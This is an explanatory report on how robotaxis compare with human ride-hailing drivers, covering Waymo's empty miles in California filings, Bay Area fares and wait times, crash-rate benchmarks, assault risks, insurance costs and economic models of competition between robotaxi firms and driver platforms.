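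If the same 100 cars are split evenly between two separate apps, the average distance rises 41%, to 0.35 miles, because a rider on one app can't get a closer car on the other. The loss is smaller with human drivers, because a driver who waits with both apps open counts as an idle car in both. A Waymo car in San Francisco, however, is available only in Waymo's app. This is why the results of economic models depend so much on whether robotaxis and drivers share one dispatch system.

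### Wild goose chases

Long pickups also reduce the number of available cars. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, describe a failure that the economist Richard Arnott anticipated for taxis in 1996. When the price is too low for the number of cars, the platform runs out of idle cars nearby and sends distant ones. Those cars spend longer driving to each pickup, which leaves even fewer idle and makes later pickups longer still.

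A made-up service with 200 cars in the same 25 square miles gives an idea of the size of the problem. If each ride takes 15 minutes and cars average 12 miles an hour, then:

*trips per hour = (all cars − idle cars) / (hours per pickup + hours per ride)*

| Idle cars | Average pickup distance | Pickup time | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 miles | 1.3 minutes | 369 |
| 16 | 0.63 miles | 3.1 minutes | 609 |
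| 4 | 1.25 miles | 6.3 minutes | 553 |
| 1 | 2.5 miles | 12.5 minutes | 434 |

The service completes the most trips when about 16 cars are idle. If demand leaves only one idle, almost every car is busy, but the service completes 29% fewer trips, or 434 an hour, because about 90 cars are on their way to a rider at any moment. It could complete the same number of trips with about 81 cars idle, 10 on their way to riders and pickups of 1.4 minutes.

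Castillo and his co-authors used Uber data to show that these chases happen. The later version of their paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, lists low driver earnings as part of the cycle. It finds that a platform can escape the cycle by raising prices, either all the time or only when demand is high, or by making certain changes to its matching algorithm.

A fixed robotaxi fleet doesn't shrink when earnings fall, as a group of drivers may, but it also doesn't grow when fares rise. Higher fares can therefore stop cars from being sent to distant pickups only by reducing demand.

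Waymo doesn't seem to have had a general shortage of cars. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, it fulfilled between 95.0% and 95.9% of requests in every quarter of 2025. These figures probably leave out people who opened the app, saw a long wait and didn't request a ride.

### Waymo's mileage in California

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) provides the best long record. It adds up the monthly totals that Waymo filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) from August 2023, when Waymo's full-time commercial service began in San Francisco, to December 2025. Over those 29 months Waymo completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger aboard. It drove an average of 6.3 miles per trip, 2.9 of them empty.

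The filings split mileage into three parts: miles driven while repositioning or waiting for a request, miles driven to a confirmed pickup, and miles driven with a passenger. In the first month of commercial service, cars carried a passenger for only 36% of their miles. From mid-2025, the share levelled off at 55% to 57%.

Pickup miles fell slowly but steadily as a share of total miles, as the density formula predicts for a growing fleet. Abdelhalim also attributes the decline to more cars and more riders. The share of miles without an assigned trip fluctuated with no clear trend. Cars found passengers faster. The average gap between trips was about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8.

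Rides also became longer in the second half of 2025, probably because Waymo expanded into suburbs and onto freeways. Abdelhalim found that the longer rides made little difference to the share of miles driven with a passenger, although longer rides ought to raise it.

The plateau did not last. Hubbard reports that 41.1% of Waymo's California miles were empty in the second quarter of 2026 and 47.9% in the third. The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* gives an earlier point in the same state data:

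| Period | Share of miles with a passenger |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 36% |
| January 2024 | 48.5% |
| Second half of 2025 | 55–57% |
| April to June 2026 | 58.9% |
| July to September 2026 | 52.1% |

Between the last two quarters, Waymo's mileage rose 18%, to 33.3 million, while its rides fell 3%. Empty miles per ride rose from about 2.8 to 3.9, reversing about half of the improvement since launch. In the earlier cost example, a fall in the paid share of miles from 58.9% to 52.1% would raise the cost of a paid mile from $2.41 to $2.72.

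Most of the increase came from cars without an assigned ride, whose mileage rose 50% in one quarter. That rise suggests, as a rough estimate, that waiting and repositioning made up about 82% of empty miles in the third quarter if pickup mileage stayed the same, and about 66% if pickup mileage grew as fast as total mileage.

Hubbard offers three explanations but says that the data are not enough to tell which is right. Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, sent cars to prepare new territory, or positioned them poorly while its freeway service was only partly restored. If the first two are right, much of the empty driving results from expansion and should shrink when growth slows. A surplus of cars would also shorten riders' waits, so empty miles are not always a sign of bad dispatching.

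The next filings may not settle the matter either. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo again paused freeway rides in November 2026, this time nationwide, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene.

### Are drivers' cars empty less often?

Abdelhalim cites a 2019 estimate by Henao and colleagues that over 40% of the miles in ordinary ride-hailing are empty. Waymo's share of 41% to 48% in 2026 looks no better, but the two figures are hard to compare.

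Estimates of empty miles based on app data miss any driving done before the driver switches on the app, such as a 20-mile trip from home to a busy district. They can also count a mile as empty in Uber's records when the driver is carrying a Lyft passenger. Abdelhalim told Streetsblog SF that sending robotaxis out from depots requires quite a bit of empty driving, whereas drivers already have some "natural" distribution across a city because they start from home. The platform pays nothing for this distribution, but drivers pay for the fuel to travel in from home.

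The areas served also differ, which should favour Waymo. It began in dense parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles, where the next rider is rarely far away, while drivers also take people to distant suburbs and may come back empty. But Waymo is at a disadvantage because it is newer. Its trips grew by an average of 15% a month in Abdelhalim's data, enough to double in five months, and it had to position cars for riders who hadn't signed up yet.

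These differences could hide a modest advantage for either side, but probably not a large one for robotaxis. After three years and several million rides a quarter, robotaxis' empty driving has not fallen to very low levels. David Zipper, a contributing writer at Bloomberg, told Streetsblog SF that industry insiders had assured him it would.

### Fares and waits in the San Francisco Bay Area

Obi, a firm that tracks ride-hailing prices in real time, compared fares and waiting times for four services in the Bay Area (Obi, 2026). It simulated 94,348 ride requests between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*. The average fares and waits below come from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, and the median fares from TaxiPoint.

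| Service | Average fare | Median fare | Average estimated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (employee at the wheel) | $8.17 | $7.39 | 15.3 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 | 5.1 minutes |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 | 3.2 minutes |
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 | 5.7 minutes |

Only Waymo's cars were robotaxis in the strict sense, because Tesla's Bay Area cars had employees in the driver's seat. Tesla's low fare therefore can't come from saving a driver's pay. Tesla was probably subsidising the rides, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Its fares also showed no sign of rising with demand, which may have made its long waits worse.

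Waymo's average fare was 12.7% above Uber's and 27.3% above Lyft's, compared with a premium of 30% to 40% in mid-2025. Since April 2025 Waymo's average had fallen 3.6%, while Uber's had risen 12% and Lyft's 7%. On these figures, Uber's higher prices account for about 70% of the narrowing between Uber and Waymo. But Obi's later sample covered the holiday period from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, so part of the rise at Uber and Lyft since April may be seasonal. The quotes presumably exclude tips, and a 13% tip to an Uber driver would close the remaining gap with Waymo.

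The waits fit the density formula fairly well. Waymo had more than 1,000 cars in the area and Tesla about 170. With six times as many Waymo cars over the same area, Tesla's waits should be about 2.4 times as long as Waymo's, and in Obi's data they were 2.7 times as long. By the same formula, Uber's shorter waits suggest that a rider had about 3.3 times as many idle Uber cars as Waymo cars within reach. These comparisons are rough because the services cover different areas and waits also depend on traffic and the route.

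Waymo's average wait had grown from 4.3 minutes in April 2025. Its off-peak waits had meanwhile fallen and were often comparable to Uber's and Lyft's, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla’s robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft or Waymo*. Both can be true only if peak waits became much longer or the later sample contained more peak-hour requests. One would expect longer peak waits from a fixed fleet with growing ridership.

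Obi's figures are offered prices and estimated waits, not records of completed rides. The estimated waits may be wrong, and Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for the same journey, so Obi's averages may differ from what regular customers pay. The data are also nearly a year old, and Waymo's fleet has grown a great deal since.

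### How much full control could add

Unlike robotaxis, drivers can decline requests. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (Tu, Khaloei and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 drivers in the waiting area of Seattle's airport in August and September 2021. The drivers reported turning down an average of 5.9% of requests in the previous week, and 32% said they had accepted every request. They rejected 24% of the hypothetical requests in the survey.

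The true rate may lie between the two. Many drivers worried that their answers would reach Uber or Lyft, so they had a reason to understate their refusals. The hypothetical trips were less attractive than everyday ones, since they included shared rides, poorly rated passengers and pickups up to 20 minutes away. Platforms already have a good deal of control over drivers. Drivers said they accept so many trips because refusing can lower their rating, earn them a timeout of up to 15 minutes or get their account closed, and because they have only about five seconds to decide.

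The density formula gives an idea of what refusals cost. If each driver declines a share *q* of requests at random, the rider in effect has only (1 − *q*) times as many idle cars:

*pickup distance with refusals = pickup distance without them / √(1 − q)*

At a refusal rate of 5.9%, the average pickup was 3% longer, and at 24% it was 15% longer, plus a few seconds for each refusal. Splitting the cars between two apps made it 41% longer. So a robotaxi firm that starts a separate app could easily lose more from having a small fleet than it gains from cars that never refuse.

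The effect on total mileage is even smaller. By the estimates above, driving to pickups made up between 9% and 16% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026. If a service with drivers had the same share of pickup miles, ending refusals would save between 0.3% and 2% of its total miles.

Tu and colleagues found that drivers are less likely to accept a request the longer the pickup takes. This is annoying for distant riders, but it may help the service overall, because a driver who turns down a distant pickup stays available for a closer one. In a shortage, such refusals slow a wild goose chase. A robotaxi firm has to build a limit on pickup times into its dispatch software to get the same effect.

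The value of size also shows up in data from Lyft. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied about 47 million rides in the Los Angeles area and two neighbouring markets. Part of their work estimates how drivers' time and riders' interest combine to produce rides:

*completed rides = A × (app openings)^α × (driver hours)^β*

Here *A* stands for how productive a market is apart from its size. The exponents α and β give the percentage increase in rides from 1% more app openings and 1% more driver hours, respectively. Li and colleagues estimated them separately for 525 combinations of area, time slot and day of the week. On average, α and β added up to more than one, which means that doubling both app openings and driver hours more than doubles rides. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

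If the exponents added up to 1.1 (an illustrative figure), two apps that split the riders and drivers equally would together complete 7% fewer rides than one combined app. Rides also responded more to extra app openings than to extra driver hours, which is a disadvantage for a firm that adds cars ahead of demand. These results are preliminary. The data contain no direct record of idle time, so Li and colleagues inferred it from the gaps between trips, and drivers may have spent some of that time carrying Uber passengers.

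Controlling where cars wait looks more valuable than controlling whether they refuse trips, since waiting and repositioning account for most of Waymo's empty miles. Li and colleagues are simulating what would happen if Lyft drivers started their shifts in slightly different places or an hour earlier or later. In the early results, changing the starting place added more rides than changing the time. A robotaxi firm can simply tell its cars where to start, but drivers also move when they know what a trip is worth. After Lyft guaranteed drivers 70% of what riders pay after external fees and began showing them the split for each trip, the share of their trips that started in busy areas rose by 17%.

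Full control could therefore probably make a fleet of the same size somewhat more efficient. However, Waymo has had that control from the start, and the share of its miles driven without an assigned trip has not declined steadily.

### Congestion

Whether robotaxis add to traffic depends on which trips they replace. Replacing an Uber trip that has about as many empty miles changes traffic little, but if the rider would have taken a bus or stayed at home, the whole journey is extra traffic, including the empty miles. Riders also don't share much, as Waymo's trips carried an average of 1.4 passengers throughout the period Abdelhalim studied.

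Waymo still provides a small share of ride-hailing trips in California. Uber and Lyft together complete roughly 25 to 27 million trips a month in the state, according to Donnelly in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, while Waymo completed 1.5 million in September 2026. If robotaxis took over the rest, small differences in empty miles per ride would add up. Waymo's second-quarter and third-quarter records differ by a little over one empty mile per ride, which would come to about 30 million miles a month on 26 million trips.

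The effect of empty miles on traffic depends as much on where and when they occur as on how many there are. An empty car circling downtown at 5 p.m. delays other traffic more than one on a quiet street at 3 a.m. The public filings don't show how many empty miles fall into each category, because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of them. According to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, the public versions omit those parts while the commission reviews the claims. Zipper argues that empty robotaxis worsen congestion in places that are already congested. That is plausible for San Francisco and Los Angeles, but nobody outside Waymo has the data to measure it.

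A robotaxi firm has some reason to park its idle cars, because each empty mile costs it about 70 cents in the earlier cost example. But the firm doesn't pay for the delays its cars cause other people, so it will drive more empty miles than it would if it had to.

Human drivers are among those other people, and slow traffic hurts them more than most because they spend their whole working day in it. The driver with the $20 trip keeps $10 after car costs for half an hour's work. If extra traffic adds two minutes to each cycle and the pay per trip stays the same, the driver completes 1.875 trips an hour instead of two, and net hourly pay falls from $20 to $18.75. Over a 40-hour week the driver would lose $50, even if no rider switched to a robotaxi. A per-minute rate would make up part of this loss. The two minutes is an assumption, and probably more than robotaxis add in most places today.

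## Safety records: crashes, assaults and who is exposed

Robotaxis change the crash risk for everyone on the road because software replaces the human driver and the car often has nobody in it.

### Waymo's crash record

The newest comparison is Waymo's own. It covers the 271.3 million miles the company's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault.

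| Outcome | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

These rates correspond to roughly 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious crashes instead of 58. If crashes are independent random events, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) is 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones. These rough ranges account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

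The reduction in injury crashes is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 against an expected 404. It had 7 with pedestrians against 93, and 88 rear-end crashes against 169. The rear-end reduction is probably smaller because a careful robotaxi can't do much about a driver who runs into it from behind. An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern over the first 56.7 million miles. It put the reduction in intersection injury crashes at 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the paper's 11 crash types.

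The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, paid for a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of crashes that robotaxi firms must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Across 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 64 Waymo crashes met or might meet that standard. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% lower. The study isn't fully independent, since it relies on Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons.

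Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites their finding that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

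Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for them.

### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

A human benchmark starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven. Researchers restrict both to the places and road types where the robotaxis operate. Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which it puts at 32%:

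*human injury-crash rate = vehicles in police-reported injury crashes / ((1 − unreported share) × miles driven)*

The correction multiplies the human rate by 1.47. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The human rate has to count crashed vehicles because Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

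The choice of area affects the human benchmark more than the correction does. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo used the county and gave most weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's comparison is closer to like-for-like, but its result depends on a model of where crashes happen.

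Waymo's own rate of 0.67 includes minor injuries that would probably never have reached a police database, so comparing it with the lower benchmark would be unfair. That comparison would cut Waymo's San Francisco reduction from 90% to 47%. When Teoh and colleagues filtered out such minor injuries, Waymo's rate fell to 0.31, 76% below their benchmark. Neither comparison adjusts for time of day.

Empty cars also make robotaxis' injury figures look better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a robotaxi with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect across all US operators, using crashes that caused at least a moderate injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When only occupied robotaxis were counted, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars account for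 about 42% of the gap.

That calculation concerns how bad crashes are, not how often they happen. Airbags in a Waymo car inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate. But part of the reduction in injuries comes from having no driver to injure.

### Are ride-hail drivers safer than average?

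Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to the average motorist, but someone who takes a robotaxi instead of an Uber avoids an Uber driver. Ride-hail drivers may be safer than average, since the average includes people who drive drunk, which a working driver has strong reasons not to do. If their injury-crash rate were half the average, Waymo's reduction relative to them would be 64%. But they may also be less safe than average. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, note that they tend to be younger, are more often men and drive longer hours, all of which raise their risk.

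Chen and Shladover, whose work California's Department of Motor Vehicles funded, compared the services within San Francisco:

| Service | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2022–23 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, 2022–23 | 0.73 million | 44 | 60.5 |

With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 24, so it can't be distinguished from Uber's. Cruise's crash rate looks about four times that of Uber's drivers, but by Cruise's own benchmark it was slightly safer than human ride-hail drivers. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* reports that researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech, with support from Cruise and General Motors, set that benchmark at one crash for every 15,414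 miles of human ride-hail driving, or 65 per million.

Both benchmarks have problems. Uber drivers don't report every minor collision, while robotaxi firms had to report almost any contact, so the Uber rate is probably too low. Traffic was also unusual in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Michigan and Virginia Tech estimate may be too high because it combined two sets of records and could have counted some crashes twice.

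Better data exist, but the public can't see most of them. Uber and Lyft have to report mileage and crashes to California, but Chen and Shladover found that regulators had let them and the robotaxi firms redact most of what they filed. Waymo says it doesn't compare itself with taxi or ride-hail drivers because public data are lacking. Nobody has measured Waymo's advantage over these drivers well, but it is probably still large, since they would have to cause injury crashes 82% less often than average to match it.

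### Other robotaxi firms

Other US operators publish little or no mileage, so researchers can't calculate comparable crash rates for them and can only look at what kinds of crashes they have. Teoh and colleagues judged the robotaxi the likely or possible main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes that were serious enough to report, and in 10 of Waymo's 64. There are too few crashes to show a real difference between the two firms.

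Jang covered every firm that files federal crash reports and found that robotaxis rarely run into the car in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often. The figure is 14 without the largest operator, but its uncertainty interval runs from 0 to 45. Robotaxis also had relatively few single-vehicle crashes and few collisions while turning across oncoming traffic.

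A firm could have this reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often. Jang also found that the operators' written accounts can mislead. A language model that classified crashes from these accounts identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 cases where the recorded point of contact showed that it was. Jang's rear-end estimate uses the recorded contact points instead. Waymo's record is therefore poor evidence about Tesla, Zoox or Apollo Go, and Cruise's record shows that two firms in the same city can have very different results.

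### Failures that crash rates miss

A robotaxi can behave dangerously without hitting anyone. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported a series of similar violations, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December. None of these incidents would appear in an injury-crash rate, even though a car that passes a stopped school bus could hit a child crossing the road.

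In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, who had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, opened an investigation. The crash is relevant to whether the cars are careful enough around schools, which a citywide average can't show, but it doesn't overturn a comparison based on hundreds of millions of miles.

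The statistics also mostly omit blocked streets. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended service. Many cars had asked remote staff for confirmation at the same time. A shared weakness also stopped many Apollo Go cars at once in Wuhan a few months later. Human drivers handle dark traffic lights badly too, but they don't depend on remote staff to confirm what to do.

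Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a third car, the crash doesn't count. Robotaxis could therefore cause crashes among other cars without making Waymo's record worse.

Teoh and colleagues' data make it unlikely that Waymo's cars greatly increased human drivers' crashes up to 2024. Waymo drove 13.5 million of the roughly 10.5 billion non-freeway miles in the San Francisco urban area that year, or about 0.13%. To raise human drivers' crashes there by 1%, its cars would have had to cause about 210 extra crash involvements, 11 times as many as they had themselves. In Phoenix, human drivers had 110,846 crash involvements in 2021 and 110,130 in 2024, while Waymo's yearly mileage grew from 0.3 million to 20.9 million. These totals could still hide an effect on a few busy streets.

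Robotaxis can also cause crashes by adding traffic. Their overall effect depends on which trips they replace, so Waymo is wrong to argue that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased crashes. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, a robotaxi could drive five and a half miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. But if the rider would otherwise have taken a bus that runs anyway, every robotaxi mile adds some risk.

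### Assaults on riders and drivers

Uber's US safety reports for 2017 to 2022 list 12,522 reports of the most serious kinds of sexual assault and misconduct, or about two per million trips. Citing sealed court records, The New York Times reported in August 2025 that Uber had received 400,181 reports of sexual assault or misconduct over the same years. Uber said about three-quarters of these concerned less serious behaviour, such as comments about someone's appearance. Many victims never report an assault, so even the larger number may be incomplete.

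Drivers are also victims of assault. In Uber's first safety report, which covered 2017 and 2018, riders made up 45% of the people accused. Drivers are alone with strangers, often at night, and have to watch the road while a passenger sits behind them.

Juries have disagreed about how far Uber is responsible for assaults on passengers. In September 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety, but that this was not a substantial factor in the assault on the woman who sued. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to another woman because the driver who raped her had acted as Uber's agent. Although Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, verdicts like the one in Phoenix could make human-driven rides more expensive.

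A robotaxi eliminates the risk of assault between driver and rider, but it doesn't protect riders from other people. In San Francisco in 2024, men stood in front of a Waymo car, which kept it from moving, and harassed the woman inside. A human driver might have backed away or told them to leave.

### Safety for drivers who lose the work

At the crash rate Waymo uses as its human benchmark, a ride-hail driver who covers 30,000 miles a year would be in a crash that injures someone about once every nine years, or once every 22 years at Teoh and colleagues' lower rate. Over a 20-year career, the driver would have about a 12% chance of being in at least one crash that seriously injures or kills someone. The injured person is not always the driver, and these rates describe average motorists, so the risk for ride-hail drivers could be higher or lower.

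Drivers also face violence. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has estimated that taxi drivers are more than 20 times as likely to be murdered at work as other workers. That estimate is old and comes from a time when taxi passengers paid mainly in cash. Ride-hailing apps take payment electronically and record who the rider is, which ought to deter robbers.

Drivers replaced by robotaxis avoid these dangers but lose their income from driving. At the $20 net hourly pay in the earlier example, a driver who works 2,000 hours a year would lose $40,000 and avoid roughly a 0.6% yearly chance of being in a serious crash. A driver who switches to delivering meals by car no longer risks assault by passengers but could still be in a crash.

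Drivers who keep working may not become safer. If robotaxis take the steady daytime demand and leave drivers the evening peaks, drivers will work more of their hours at night, when crash rates are generally higher. They may also have to drive further to find each passenger. Adding two empty miles to a ten-mile trip would increase a driver's exposure to traffic by a fifth for the same fare.

### From fewer crashes to cheaper insurance

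The robotaxi firm gets the financial benefit of fewer crashes first, through lower claims. How quickly its premiums fall depends on how far insurers trust its record. They commonly blend a customer's own claims with those of a larger group:

*expected claims = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × benchmark*

*Z* is the credibility of the customer's record, between 0 and 1, and rises as the insurer sees more of that record. If a fleet's claims are 90% below the human benchmark and the insurer sets *Z* at 0.5, it will expect future claims to be only 45% below the benchmark. An insurer has reason to choose a lower *Z* when the cars start driving in snow or on freeways, where a good record on city streets is less informative.

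If insurance fell from 50 to 23 cents a mile, as Goldman Sachs expects by 2040, a paid mile in the earlier cost example would cost 50 cents less. Fewer liability claims won't produce all of that saving, because those claims cover only harm to other people and their property. The firm still has to repair its own cars, and a bump that would only scratch an ordinary car can break an expensive sensor and put a robotaxi out of service.

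## Economic models of competition between robotaxi firms and driver platforms

Cheaper insurance lowers a robotaxi firm's costs, but how much of the saving reaches riders depends on competition. When a robotaxi firm cuts its fares, a driver platform can match them, take a smaller share of the fare, or accept losing some riders. Each response affects drivers' pay differently. Few cities have had robotaxis long enough to show which response prevails, so economists have modeled the possibilities with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the others choose.

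### What these models can show

To build such a model, an economist lists the players, such as a platform, a robotaxi firm, drivers and riders, and specifies what each wants, what each can choose and in what order they move. The economist then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

These models produce conditional results. For example, a new robotaxi service can leave people worse off overall if riders are impatient and robotaxis are expensive. Economists can also use the proof to help identify which assumption matters, because the result disappears when they change it.

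These models can't predict how many minutes a rider in San Francisco will wait, because their equations for demand and driver supply are simple, often linear, so that economists can solve them. Many of the results also show only that some combination of costs and preferences leads to an outcome, not that the combination is common.

### Why a platform can win with higher costs

In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu model competition between a driver platform and a robotaxi firm that owns its cars. The two firms compete for the same riders, who care about the fare and the wait. The robotaxi firm has to buy its cars before it can earn revenue from them. The platform sets its commission, and drivers then decide whether the pay is worth their time. Noh and colleagues compare a market with only one of the firms to a market that the other firm enters.

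The key assumption is that the platform can change its supply quickly and at little risk, while the robotaxi firm can't. In larger markets, the platform then often attracts more riders and earns higher profits, even if its rides cost more to provide. It also has shorter waits and higher fares.

In the earlier cost example, a robotaxi costs $2.63 per paid mile, so it makes a profit of 70 cents a mile at a fare of $3.33. If a price war pushed the fare down to $2.33, the firm would lose 30 cents a mile, or about $9,700 a year on each car. It would still keep the cars running, because a parked car would cost it $35,000 a year.

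At the same fare, the platform would keep 70 cents a mile instead of $1.00. Its driver would earn $11.60 an hour after car costs instead of $20. Many drivers would therefore stop working, and the platform would sell fewer rides, but it wouldn't lose money on the rides it did sell. A robotaxi firm that foresees this has good reason to buy fewer cars, which leaves more of the market to the platform.

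In *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026), Tunca and Xu cite GM, which withdrew from Cruise, as an example of a firm that could not recover what it had spent. The platform's advantage is probably greater in large markets, where a robotaxi firm must risk more capital to match the platform's coverage. Waymo has nevertheless entered large markets. MBI Deep Dives' *The Fleet Owners' Push for Aggregating Demand*, an investor newsletter, quotes an estimate that the metropolitan areas where Waymo operates account for roughly 27% of US ride-hailing demand.

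Noh's dissertation, *Evolution and Current Practices of Ride Services*, contains an earlier version of the model. When each kind of firm has the market to itself, the firm that owns its cars earns higher profits and produces shorter delays and greater total welfare than the driver platform, because it controls its fleet centrally. When the two compete, these results mostly reverse, so the platform in this model is harder to beat on fares even though it isn't better at moving passengers.

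The dissertation applies the same reasoning to traditional taxi companies. Uber and Lyft did take a large share of their business, which is some evidence for the model. But taxi companies had no prospect of eliminating drivers' pay, so their losses are weaker evidence about robotaxi firms, whose own fleets might become much cheaper to run.

The Bay Area price data fit the model only partly. Uber's waits were shorter than Waymo's, as the model predicts for a dominant platform, but its fares were lower too. Tesla's service was slow and cheap, as the model predicts for an owned fleet, although it still had employees at the wheel. The business school's article states that robotaxi rides usually cost more than platform rides, whereas Tunca says in WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis* (2026) that they tend to cost less. The business school's article is right about Waymo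 in the Bay Area.

### How a new competitor can lengthen waits

Noh and colleagues also find that when a robotaxi firm enters a market with a dominant platform, the total number of cars may fall and riders may wait longer, even though the new firm adds its own cars.

In Tunca's explanation, the robotaxi firm sets low fares to attract riders, and the platform has to match or undercut them. Lower fares attract people who would otherwise have travelled another way, so ride requests increase. Lower fares also leave less money to pay drivers, so some of them stop driving.

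A robotaxi firm's entry can reduce the total number of cars in a city only if drivers respond strongly to pay. Suppose 1,000 drivers are working when a firm adds 200 robotaxis, and the competition lowers drivers' hourly pay by 15%. If the elasticity of driver supply (the percentage change in the number of drivers when pay changes by 1%) is 2, about 278 drivers leave and the total falls to 922 cars. If the elasticity is 1, only 150 leave and the total rises to 1,050. Even when the total rises, waits can get longer if there are many new riders or if splitting the cars between two apps makes pickups longer.

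Riders get a cheaper ride in return. If the fare falls by $2 and the wait grows by four minutes, a rider who values time at $30 an hour breaks even, and one who values it at $60 an hour is $2 worse off.

On trips that would have happened anyway, however, the lower fare doesn't change total welfare, because riders gain what providers lose, while the four extra minutes are a loss. Entry must make up for that loss by using fewer resources per ride or by making worthwhile extra trips possible. Noh and colleagues find that entry may lower social welfare under two conditions, high robotaxi costs and impatient riders. A robotaxi firm with high costs saves few resources, and impatient riders lose more from each extra minute.

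They conclude that regulators should be careful about admitting robotaxi services that aren't cost-efficient enough. This advice is hard to follow because a regulator would need to know the firm's costs. Costs may also fall as a firm gains experience, so keeping out a high-cost firm gives it less chance to lower them. The warning is more useful as an argument against subsidies, which Tunca also mentions, because a firm that needs public money to enter is more likely to have high costs.

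### Why cheaper cars need not mean cheaper rides

Noh and colleagues give the robotaxi firm and the platform separate fleets. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, ask how much that separation matters. Their model includes riders, human drivers and one or more robotaxi suppliers. The suppliers have a fixed fleet, while total demand may be high or low. Drivers then join until their hourly earnings equal the minimum they will work for.

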